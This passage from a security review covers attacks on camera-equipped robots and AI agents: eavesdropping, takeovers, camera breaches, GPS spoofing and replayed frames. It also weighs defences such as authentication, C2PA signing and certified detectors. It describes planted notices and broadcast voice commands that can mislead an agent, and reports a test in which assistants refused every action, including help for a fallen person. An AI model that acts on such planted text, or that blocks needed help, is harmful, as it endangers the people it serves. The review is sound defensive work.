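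|---|---|---|---|
| Cable emissions (Long and colleagues) | A grey image of the live scene | A receiver and the camera's timing | 1 cm to 5 m |
| Induced emissions (Yan and colleagues) | Sound, or the state of a fan or lamp | A transmitter, a receiver and tests on the same model of device | Up to 6 m, or 30 m with an amplifier; about 30 cm for microphones |
| Traffic from several cameras (Yetim and colleagues) | One vehicle's position | Encrypted packets and training data from the same camera layout | Wireless range, in simulation |
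| Traffic from one camera (Dong and colleagues) | Whether a vehicle passed, and when | Encrypted packets, the camera's location and a trained detector | Wireless range, in simulation |
| Robot movements (Peng and colleagues) | Whether a known recording was in the training data | The recording and the ability to query the model | Any |
| Inference from video (Zhang and colleagues) | Probable personal attributes | The video | Any |

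An image contains the most information, but an intruder may not need one. An intruder choosing when to enter the loading bay only needs to know that nothing has moved there for ten minutes, and the camera's traffic could show that to someone on the street. The intruder does need an image to read a document or tell a guard from a forklift, and must bring an antenna within a few metres of the camera to get one. Traffic could also help with an attack on integrity. Someone planning to replay video of an empty bay could use traffic to learn when the bay is normally empty, and so when the recording would least surprise a guard.

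## Audits, breaches and incidents in deployed systems

Experiments show what an attacker could do to a robot or a camera. It is harder to establish what attackers have done to products that people own, because some public reports describe flaws, others describe exposure, and far fewer describe attacks with an identifiable victim. A researcher who discovers that anyone can log in to the warehouse's loading-bay camera has found a flaw. If an internet scan then finds 500 cameras of the same model that accept connections from anyone, it has measured exposure. Neither finding shows that an intruder looked through any of the cameras.

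### What left the Unitree G1

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot with a depth camera, microphones and a lidar. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took one apart, examined its software and recorded what it sent over the internet. During a ten-minute recording, the robot sent data on its battery levels, orientation, joint positions, running programs and their memory use to two servers that the study places in China. It did so without requesting its owner's consent and offered no setting to turn the reports off.

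The study's summary also lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but the recording does not support this. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection could not confirm it. They found programs that capture sound, video and lidar scans, and software that can stream video to a cloud service, but they did not observe the robot sending those data.

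The study's own figures also conflict. It gives the rate of transmission to the main server as about 1.03 megabits a second, and the total over ten minutes as 187,378 bytes. That total works out at

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

which is about 400 times lower than the stated rate. At 1.03 megabits a second, the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes. A rate of 2,500 bits a second is enough for status reports but far too low for ordinary video. The byte count therefore fits the modest finding, that the robot sends technical data without asking, and not the alarming one. A longer recording, made while someone was using the robot's voice and video functions, might show more.

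The study's conclusions call for some caution because Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of security software that the study recommends. But he and his colleagues rate the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that the others they have seen are even less secure.

### Ways into the same robot

Makris and Finisterre found a way to take complete control of the G1 and three other Unitree models from within Bluetooth range. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), every robot used the same built-in encryption keys and failed to check the data it received during Wi-Fi set-up. An infected robot could in principle infect others. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models at the time.

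The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published the flaw on 20 September, after the company stopped replying in July. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It had faced a similar disclosure that spring, over a backdoor in one of its robots. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree replied that its newer models, including the humanoids, were unaffected.

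In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two new routes to full control of the G1. One requires a connection to the robot's network, and the other starts over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth route originally depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which unlocked a robot's secret key for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). Unitree added that check and paid Laflamme $5,000. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not identify a firmware release that fixes them.

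Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread on only two machines in one room. He says an attacker could next tamper with the robot's perception or replace its onboard AI models, among other things. This inference is reasonable because all the sensor data pass through the robot's computer, but he reported no attack on a customer's robot.

### Robot vacuums, from a warning to an attack

Robot vacuums are the most common household robots with cameras, and people were victimized after a flaw in one brand became known. In December 2023, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke explained at a conference how to bypass the four-digit PIN that protected the live video on Ecovacs vacuums. They had already warned Ecovacs. Only the phone app checked the PIN, not the robot or the company's server, so anyone who connected without the app could bypass it.

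Five months later, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard odd noises from his vacuum and saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum. Almost at once it began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his son. On the same day, someone used another vacuum to chase a dog in Los Angeles, and five days later someone shouted abuse through a third at its owner in El Paso.

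Ecovacs told Swenson that an intruder had probably obtained his password from another website where he had also used it. The company said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. But a stolen password should not have been enough, because the video and remote control also required the PIN. The known PIN flaw could explain how the attackers got past it, though nobody has publicly established that they used the flaw. Ecovacs said it had since fixed the flaw, but Giese said the fix was insufficient. The total number of victims is unknown.

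In an October 2024 test, ABC journalists and a researcher watched live video from an Ecovacs vacuum with its owner's consent. Fell (2024), in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*, reported that the company itself collected photographs, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes. Ecovacs replied that these users were willingly taking part in a product improvement programme. This collection creates another store of home images that someone could steal, though it is not itself a breach.

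In 2025, Giese, Luedtke and a colleague reported three more flaws, one of which could let an attacker send malicious firmware to a vacuum's base station. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2025) lists the corrected software versions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that the company had released updates for every affected device and that the agency knew of no public exploitation.

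Other makers have similar problems. ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking* reports that two South Korean agencies tested six popular models and found weak protection in three. An attacker could remotely switch on the camera of one model, and outsiders could access photographs taken during cleaning by the other two. Six models are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are across the whole market.

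### One owner, 7,000 robots

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal extracted the digital token that proved he owned his new DJI Romo vacuum, so that he could steer it with a game controller. DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could open their live cameras, turn on their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes they cleaned (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

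Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. According to Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, DJI responded within 24 hours, and access has been closed since 11 February. The technology site The Verge, which had helped verify the flaw, criticised DJI's first statement for suggesting that the company had already discovered it in January.

A similar disclosure followed in July. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, describes an unpatched fault in the cloud service of another maker, SharkNinja. The fault left millions of devices vulnerable and could expose their cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

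The DJI flaw and the Unitree cloud flaw have the same cause. Each service checked that the user had a valid account but not that the user owned the robot. Stronger encryption between robot and cloud would not have helped, because the service itself granted the access. Like the warehouse gateway, a manufacturer's cloud is a shared path, but it puts confidentiality at risk on a far larger scale because one missing check can expose thousands of robots at once.

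### Counting open cameras

Paganini (2026), in *21,786 Home Cameras, No Password, No Warning*, reports that the company Mysterium VPN searched a public index of internet-connected devices in May 2026 and found more than three million cameras and video recorders that answered requests from the open internet. Of these, 21,786 (less than 1%) were streaming live video that anyone could watch without a login.

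Cruz (2025), in *Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet*, reported more than 40,000 open cameras. According to Hackread's *US Tops List of Unsecured Cameras Exposing Homes and Offices*, researchers at the security company Bitsight identified each camera's manufacturer, then tried the addresses where that manufacturer's cameras provide an image. They counted a camera if it returned a live screenshot without requiring a password.

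Mysterium's figure came from an existing index and Bitsight's from direct tests, so each could include cameras that the other missed, and the difference between them does not show that the problem halved in a year. Both are probably too low as counts of cameras that a stranger could watch. As 404 Media, a technology news site, points out, Bitsight did not try to guess passwords, and many owners never change the default one. But some open cameras, such as those that show a beach or a ski slope, may be public on purpose.

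The number of exposed devices is also a poor estimate of the number compromised. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, found 5,313 exposed video recorders that resembled one involved in an attack. He checked the first 1,000 against a public database of abuse complaints, and 38 had complaints from the previous 90 days. Applying that 3.8% to the whole group gives about 202 compromised recorders. He considers this estimate conservative because it excludes dormant infections. It would also exclude recorders whose intruders only watched, because abuse complaints generally concern devices that attack other computers.

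None of these counts shows what receives the video. A camera might feed a guard's screen, a disk that nobody looks at or an AI agent that unlocks doors, and an external scan does not reveal which.

### Cameras that attackers did enter

The March 2021 breach of Verkada shows that intruders can gain access to many more cameras than they actually view. Verkada sells cameras that customers manage through its cloud service. Intruders gained administrator access through a customer-support server. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that this gave them access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada's own investigation found that they had taken video or images from 97 customers. Verkada also sold software that searched footage for particular people, but the accounts of the breach do not describe an agent acting on the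 video.

The largest recent case came to light because the attacker mistakenly left a server in Hong Kong open to the internet in July 2026. It held 2,616 files, including activity logs and pictures from strangers' cameras. Researchers at the security company Hunt.io found the server and named the operation CameraSwarm. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) summarises the logs, which show that the operator gained access to 14,530 Dahua cameras in 35 days. Most of the victims that Hunt.io could locate were in Ukraine and Russia.

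| Method | Cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 | 85% |
| Bypassing the login through a flaw | 1,923 | 13% |
| Using the serial number and the maker's relay service | 283 | 2% |

The smallest group, 283 cameras, stood behind routers that hide devices from the open internet, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign*. An exposure scan would probably have missed them, but the attacker could reach them through the cloud. In October, Ukraine's national response team also reported takeovers of Dahua cameras that involved predictable serial numbers, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026). Some of the victims may be the same.

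In May 2025, security agencies from the United States and allied countries warned in an advisory that a unit of Russian military intelligence was targeting cameras near Ukrainian border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track aid deliveries. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% were in Ukraine and about 10% in Romania. The advisory did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

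Michaels, Peled and Czerny (2026) describe one confirmed victim in their Wall Street Journal article *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War*. A poultry farmer in northern Israel opened the app for the webcam outside his chicken coop and found its language had changed to Arabic. Israel's cyber directorate established that hackers had taken control of the camera, which had a view of security forces moving along the Lebanese border.

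An attacker with physical access to a device may not need access to its network. In September 2026, a group removed a Flock Safety camera, which photographs vehicles' number plates, and extracted the data stored inside it (Security Today, *Hackers Reverse Engineer Stolen Flock Surveillance Camera Data*, 2026).

| Case | What it establishes | What outsiders obtained | Did an AI agent use the feed? |
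|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, 2025 and 2026 | Flaws | Full control of robots in tests | Yes, the robot |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Flaw | Access to nearly 7,000 vacuums, which the finder reported | Yes, the vacuum |
| Ecovacs, May 2024 | Attack | Control of at least three vacuums, with live video from at least one | Yes, the vacuum |
| Mysterium and Bitsight counts | Exposure | Not applicable | Unknown |
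| Verkada, 2021 | Attack | Access to more than 150,000 cameras | None reported |
| CameraSwarm, 2026 | Attack | Access to 14,530 cameras and some pictures | None reported |
| Cameras near borders, 2025 | Attempted and successful attacks | Views of aid routes | None reported |
| Israeli farm, 2026 | Attack | A view of troop movements | No, a farmer watched it |
| Flock camera, 2026 | Theft | Stored data | Plate-reading software, but no agent reported |

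In every attack in the table, the intruders wanted to see through the cameras or steer the robots. None of the reports describes an attacker replacing the camera images with false ones.

### False positions for aircraft and ships

Satellite navigation is different, because there attackers do supply false sensor data, every day and on a large scale. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites whose positions it knows. For satellite i, the measured distance is

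ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer broadcasts imitations of the satellite signals at slightly higher power, and the receiver locks on to them. Delaying all the imitations by one microsecond adds about 300 metres to every measured distance, but the receiver treats the shared delay as a clock error, so its computed position does not change. To change the position, the spoofer has to delay the signals by different amounts. If the altered distances all fit a single false position, the receiver's consistency check does not detect the attack, as in the undetectable attack on least squares. Jamming is a simpler attack that drowns the signals in noise, and the receiver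 can detect that it has lost its position.

OPSGROUP, an association of people who operate flights, estimated that GPS spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August, most of them near conflict zones. Some aircraft also gave false warnings that they were approaching the ground, sometimes long after leaving the area, because the false position had disrupted other onboard systems.

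In July 2019, the American container ship Manukai was approaching the port of Shanghai when its display showed another ship moving up the channel, disappearing, reappearing at the dock, and then moving again. The captain discovered the deception when he looked through his binoculars and saw that the other ship had been at the dock all along. The Manukai's own satellite receivers then failed. C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, examined the positions that ships had broadcast and found false ones for nearly 300 vessels on that day alone, but who was responsible remains unknown.

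These cases show that false sensor data can reach many machines at once, outside a laboratory and for months. But most of the victims were aircraft and ships with human crews, who could check other instruments or look outside. Many were also bystanders, since armed forces often use spoofing to protect sites from drones. An autonomous delivery robot that relied on the same signals might have no other way to check its position unless its designer had provided one. The patrol robot works indoors, so this kind of spoofing would barely affect it.

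### What papers and vulnerability lists count

Two reviews show where researchers have focused. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues contains 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026. Thirty of the attack records date from 2026. The table shows the parts of an agent that matter most for perception, plus the interface through which it acts. One record can count towards several rows.

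| Part of the agent | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Text and objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| World state and position | 4 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 4 | 4 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |

Networks and external services are among the thinly covered areas, with only six attack records and two defence records, yet real intruders have most often come in through them. Guessed passwords, carelessly run cloud services and unprotected wireless set-up account for nearly all the cases above. Coverage is thin partly because the survey concentrates on agents built on large AI models, while a separate and much older literature deals with insecure cameras and household devices. A robot maker who read only the newer work could easily spend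 too much on defending against stickers that fool cameras and too little on securing logins.

The June 2026 review by Gong and colleagues started with 290 candidate papers and kept 96. It found that research on governance and on the ecosystem around robots, such as cloud services and communication channels, had grown more slowly than research on models and the robots themselves. It also found that privacy defences were sparser and more fragmented than security defences. Liu, Guo and colleagues used this review as a starting point for their own search, so the two reviews are not independent and their totals should not be added together.

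In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws for those in AI systems. They used keywords and then a language model to sort the results, and found 6,086 flaws disclosed from 2018 to 2025, of which 755 concerned AI data pipelines. The number of data pipeline flaws disclosed fell by 11.4% in 2025, while the total for AI rose by 34.6%.

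That figure is weak evidence about cameras. The Trend Micro researchers use "data pipelines" to mean software that collects and prepares data for AI models, which overlaps only partly with the route from a sensor to a robot's model. A flaw can also belong to several of their categories. The count depends, too, on how hard people look for flaws. The number of reported AI flaws rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 largely because Google audited TensorFlow, one of its own programs, and published what it found.

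### Why none of this is an incident rate

An incident rate has the form

rate = successful attacks / (devices in use × time)

Papers and vulnerability lists provide neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction. A scan provides part of the denominator, because it counts some devices on one occasion. CameraSwarm provides a numerator, 14,530, but only for one operator, one brand and 35 days. Michaels and colleagues quote an estimate of 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras worldwide. Dividing 14,530 by that estimate would give a very small and meaningless rate, because it would treat every undiscovered attack as if it had not happened.

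Incident databases do not fill the gap, because they mix different kinds of event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with several entries on robot vacuums. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) concerns the test the owner had agreed to, but the monitor classes it as an incident with realised harm. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) concerns Azdoufal's discovery. Only OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) describes a malicious attack, apparently one from May 2024 that the monitor filed under January 2025. A yearly count of these entries would therefore show one incident a year from 2024 to 2026, with the only malicious attack in the wrong year.

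### Has anyone deceived a deployed agent?

These sources contain no confirmed case of a malicious attacker making a civilian AI agent in ordinary use perceive something false. Mayoral-Vilches cites a survey that found no major public cyberattack of any kind on humanoid robots.

The Ecovacs intruders breached confidentiality by seeing through the camera of a working household robot, and the maker accepted that an unauthorised person had used Swenson's account. The intruders also steered the robots by remote control, which did not require deceiving the sensors.

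Two other cases come close to being attacks on an AI agent's perception. Ukrainian forces have deliberately sent Russian attack drones off course by spoofing satellite-navigation signals. The drones steer themselves, but it is debatable whether they count as AI agents, since many simply fly a programmed route. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were real, so the cars did not necessarily perceive anything false, but the protesters exploited how the cars reacted to what their sensors detected.

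Sensor deception might be rare because it can require equipment at the scene. Hiding a pedestrian from a lidar takes a laser beside the road, while an attacker can guess a password from another continent with little effort.

But under-reporting could also hide many attacks. In several of the attacks above, the attackers gave themselves away. Swenson's intruder shouted, the farmer's intruder changed the language of an app, and the CameraSwarm operator left the logs in public. Verkada, according to the Federal Trade Commission, learned of its breach after the intruders went to the press. A competent attacker would not reveal an intrusion in these ways. Attacks that falsify what an agent perceives would be even harder to recognise, because they look like ordinary malfunctions. After the replay attack on the loading bay, for example, an investigator would need the original sensor data to prove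 that the patrol robot's note about the empty bay was false, and the robot may not have kept that data.

A small calculation shows how weak the absence of reports is as evidence. Suppose a fleet of robots runs for a total of N robot-years without a reported attack, and a share d of attacks would come to light. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing no reports is e^(−rNd). Rates for which this chance is below 5% are hard to believe, which leaves

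r ≤ 3 / (Nd)

If no attacks are reported in 10,000 robot-years of operation, and every attack would have been reported, the rate is probably no more than 3 attacks per 10,000 robot-years. If only one attack in a hundred would have been reported, the same record is consistent with 3 attacks per 100 robot-years. For agents that use cameras and sensors, neither the total operating time nor the share of attacks that get reported is publicly known.

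## Tests of defences

Nobody knows how often attackers deceive robots, but a robot's owner can find out what a defence stops, what drawbacks it has and whether anyone has tried to get around it. A defence tested only against attacks designed before it existed may fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Keys, counters and clocks

Authentication lets a receiver check that a frame came from a particular camera and that nobody has changed it since. The camera holds a secret key, and for each frame it computes a short tag:

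tag = MAC(k, frame, n, t)

Here k is the key, n is a sequence number that rises by one with each frame, and t is the time of capture. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The receiver holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the frame if the result differs from the tag it received. A digital signature does a similar job with two keys. The camera signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

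If the camera and radar in the warehouse's loading bay share keys with the robot but not with the gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway can block the sensors' data but can't alter it. If the gateway checks the tags and then forwards the data without them, the attacker can still forge data from both sensors.

The sequence number stops replays, because the robot rejects any number it has already seen. It doesn't reveal a delay, because an attacker who holds back every frame by 30 seconds still delivers them all in order. A timestamp reveals the delay only if the camera and the robot agree on the time, and the DejaVu experiments showed that an attacker on the network can shift the clocks. The robot can do without a shared clock by sending the camera a random number and requiring it in the tag of the next frame the camera captures. If that frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the request,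 it is at most 0.2 seconds old.

An early prototype camera gives a rough idea of the processing time that security requires. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) measured 27 milliseconds per frame for the camera's security framework, fast enough for a sensor that produced a frame every 33 milliseconds. But the camera added a timestamp and signature only once per piece of footage, so the figure doesn't show how long signing every frame would take. The frames were also only 640 by 480 pixels, and a full high-definition frame has almost seven times as many pixels.

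### Protecting the cable inside the camera

Many image sensors send raw pixels to a processor over a link called CSI-2. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that the standard version of this link has no encryption or authentication. An attacker must open the device, but can then use a commercially available adapter to feed a computer's video into the link in place of the sensor's. The processor accepts this video as coming from its own camera, and a device that signs its pictures will sign the fake ones too.

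The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has published security specifications for it. Its *MIPI Security* describes how the parts of an imaging system first authenticate one another and set up a secure session. The sensor then adds tags to its image data, and the processor checks them. These tags should also expose the radio interference that Zhang, Yang and colleagues induced in a sensor's cable, although the robot would still lose the damaged frames.

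Manufacturers can choose how much protection to apply. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* describes an "efficiency" option, which provides tags without encryption, and a "performance" option for sensors with dedicated hardware, which can also encrypt. Manufacturers can compute tags less often or protect only parts of each frame to save power and processing. A buyer who knows only that a camera supports MIPI security therefore doesn't know how much of the picture it protects.

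Encryption at the sensor should also prevent the eavesdropping that Long and colleagues demonstrated, because the cable would radiate encrypted data instead of pixels. The efficiency option would not prevent it.

MIPI's frame counter detects lost or duplicated frames, and a timeout detects when data stop arriving. MIPI Alliance lists both as safety features, which deal with accidental faults. The authentication tag also has to cover the counter to stop a deliberate replay, as Jang recommends. Lauser and colleagues' replay attack on DDS exploited a similar unprotected counter.

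MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a further specification, released in December 2025, that protects the commands a processor sends to its sensor. An attacker who could forge those commands might change the exposure, the setting that most affected robots in the *RawVLA* tests. The alliance also promised a faster start-up mode during 2026, with half as many handshake operations, because a secure camera currently needs extra time before sending its first picture. Only members can read the specifications, so outside researchers can't easily test them, and the alliance's public descriptions contain no attack results.

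### Nikon's certificates

MIPI security ends at the processor. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, continues from there. A C2PA camera attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each picture. The manifest contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the picture, so the picture will fail the check if its pixels are later changed. A certificate links the camera's signing key to its manufacturer.

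Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025, for media organisations and other users who need highly trustworthy pictures. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, and then suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine signed and unsigned photographs into one authenticated file.

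Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of it on a screen. He didn't need to steal a key or break the encryption, because the firmware passed the signing function a picture that the camera had never taken.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. A camera kept its certificate and could go on signing if its owner never connected it to Nikon's cloud. The available checking tools could look up revoked certificates but didn't do so by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced the check, the tools rejected his pictures.

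A robot's owner controls both the camera and the program that checks its frames, so the owner can make the robot look up revoked certificates and reject every unsigned frame. This gives the owner an advantage over a newspaper's readers, who can't treat every unsigned picture as fake even though C2PA can't stop someone from removing a manifest. But the robot has to receive the list of revoked certificates, which may be difficult during a night patrol without an internet connection. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in ROS 2, where old permission files stayed valid after the owner had replaced them.

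Signing also depends on uncompromised firmware. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes a photo-authentication system that measures how much the camera's processing has changed a picture and flags large deviations. The paper calls this check a heuristic rather than a guarantee, because an attacker with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could alter the picture and report a false measurement.

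### A true photograph of a false sign

Suppose an intruder tapes up a notice that reads "Loading bay inspected and clear". The bay camera photographs the notice and signs the frame, and the robot verifies the signature. Verification is a calculation with three inputs:

Verify(public key, picture, signature) → valid or invalid

The signature check returns "valid" if the holder of the private key signed this exact picture. It does not use the state of the loading bay, so the result is the same whether the notice is true or false. A stronger signature would make the photograph harder to forge, but it would not make the notice more accurate.

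C2PA acknowledges this limit in its security guidance, using the example of a photograph of a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs what came through its lens, but a viewer may conclude that the event on the screen took place in front of the camera.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to close that gap for some pictures. Sony states that its 3D check can tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images. Even a perfect depth check wouldn't help with the notice, because real notices are flat too.

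C2PA signatures don't guarantee that a picture is recent. According to C2PA, an attacker can strip the trusted timestamp from a picture and add a later one, making an old event appear more recent. Its guidance suggests signing the content together with its original timestamp. A fresh random number in each request suits a robot better, because the robot needs to know the current state of the bay rather than preserve evidence for a court.

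### Cross-checks and 108 false alarms an hour

The robot can use a second sensor to check whether the notice is accurate, which it can't do with a signature. If the notice says that the bay is clear but the radar detects movement, the robot has a reason to doubt the notice. This works only while the attacker controls fewer than half of the relevant sensors, as the theory requires.

Attackers have already adapted to cross-checks between vehicles that share data by keeping their changes to the data within the checks' tolerance. Designers can tighten the tolerance, but this causes more false alarms.

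Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms when a robot checks every frame. At 30 frames a second and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number per hour is

30 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 108

An eight-hour shift would produce 864 false alarms. A guard who spent one minute on each would need more than 14 hours to check them all. To produce only one false alarm per shift, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0001%.

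The designer could require three suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, the rate would fall to 0.001³ × 108,000 an hour, or about one false alarm in a year of continuous operation. But a reflection that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame, the same 108 suspicious frames form about 11 groups an hour, and about nine of them last for at least three frames. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid detection by forging no more than two frames at a time.

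### What COMMIT certifies

A certified defence has a proof covering every attack within a stated range, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting inside that range. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the first such proofs for software that fuses camera and lidar data. They cover two changes to the car ahead: rotating it by up to 30 degrees either way, and placing it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away.

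The method, randomised smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of the same scene with random noise added to the pixels and lidar points. It uses the median of the results, for instance the median confidence that there is a car ahead. If the scene changes slightly, its noisy copies still overlap heavily with the old ones, so the median can't fall far. The new median is at least as high as the old results' percentile

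q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

where Mₓ and Mₚ are the largest changes in the image and the lidar points, σₓ and σₚ are the amounts of noise added to each, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. If the image changes by 0.4 times its noise and the points by 0.3 times theirs, the square root is 0.5 and q is 31%. The new median confidence is then no lower than the 31st percentile of the old results.

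A 60-degree range is far too large to cover in one step, so Huang and colleagues divided it into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and tested 1,000 noisy copies at each, or 600,000 per scene. They certified four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change, with 95% confidence. The table gives the share of scenes in which the certificate guarantees that the detector reports the car with at least 80% confidence, and the share in which it guarantees a box that overlaps the true one by at least half.

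| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: car reported | Rotation: box accurate | Distance: car reported | Distance: box accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Camera and lidar | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and lidar | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No single detector achieved both of the study's headline results for rotation, 100% certified detection and 53.2% certified box accuracy. Fusion generally helped, but the camera-only detector had a stronger guarantee of detecting a rotated car than CLOCs, a fusion detector.

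The certificates also give only a lower bound on performance. When the researchers searched for the worst rotation in steps of 0.01 degrees, the smoothed version of CLOCs still drew an accurate box in 98.4% of scenes. Its true worst-case rate therefore lies between the certified 53.2% and 98.4%. The proof depends on an assumption about how images change within each small step, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

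The certificate covers turning a car or moving it a few metres, changes that both sensors record correctly. It doesn't cover most attacks on perception, such as a printed patch, an old frame paired with a new scan, or a laser that deletes a pedestrian from the sensor data. Smoothing also adds computation when the system is in use. Even with 100 noisy copies per frame, at ten frames a second, the detector would have to run 1,000 times a second.

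Defences without a proof have a discouraging record. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have broken several earlier defences for fused sensors with attacks designed to defeat them.

### PromptShield Home

A smart-home assistant can perceive a scene correctly and still mistake a line from a television programme for an order. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for an assistant to decide whether to act, refuse or ask the user. They acted out and recorded 17 short scenes in a home. In 14 of them the assistant should do nothing, for example when a command comes from a television or someone holds a yoga pose that looks like a fall. The other three, which include a real fall, require action.

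They tested a vision model with and without a transcript of the speech, a model that processes sound and video together, and groups of models that vote, specialise or arbitrate. For comparison, they noted what a simple detector, such as one that listens for a wake word, would do in each scene, but they did not run one.

| Method | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
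| Never act | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Simple detectors (assumed behaviour) | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Three specialist models | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Arbitration between models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The specialist models had the highest accuracy because they refused everything, including help for the person who had fallen. Every configuration with a language model missed the fall. Transcripts made the vision model less safe, apparently because they contained errors. The sound-and-video model mostly asked the user what to do, but this caution was unreliable. The model changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated the test with different random settings.

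Zhang and colleagues argue that an assistant should send each decision to whichever method suits it best. A perfect choice between the simple detectors and the vision model would be right in 94.1% of scenes, but they didn't build anything that makes this choice. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the simple detectors were assumed to act in every scene. A perfect choice between always acting and never acting would score 100%.

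Pairing a sensitive fall sensor with a model that filters out false alarms is still sensible, but the experiment is far too small to show how well it would work. Failing all three action scenes is consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%, and nobody in the scenes was trying to defeat the assistant. The vision model also needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory and took between 4.9 and 8.6 seconds to answer, depending on how many frames it received.

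### Who may authorise an action

An agent doesn't have to recognise every malicious notice if notices can't authorise its actions. The patrol robot may use a "Door 14" sign to find its way, but an instruction on the wall doesn't authorise it to open the door.

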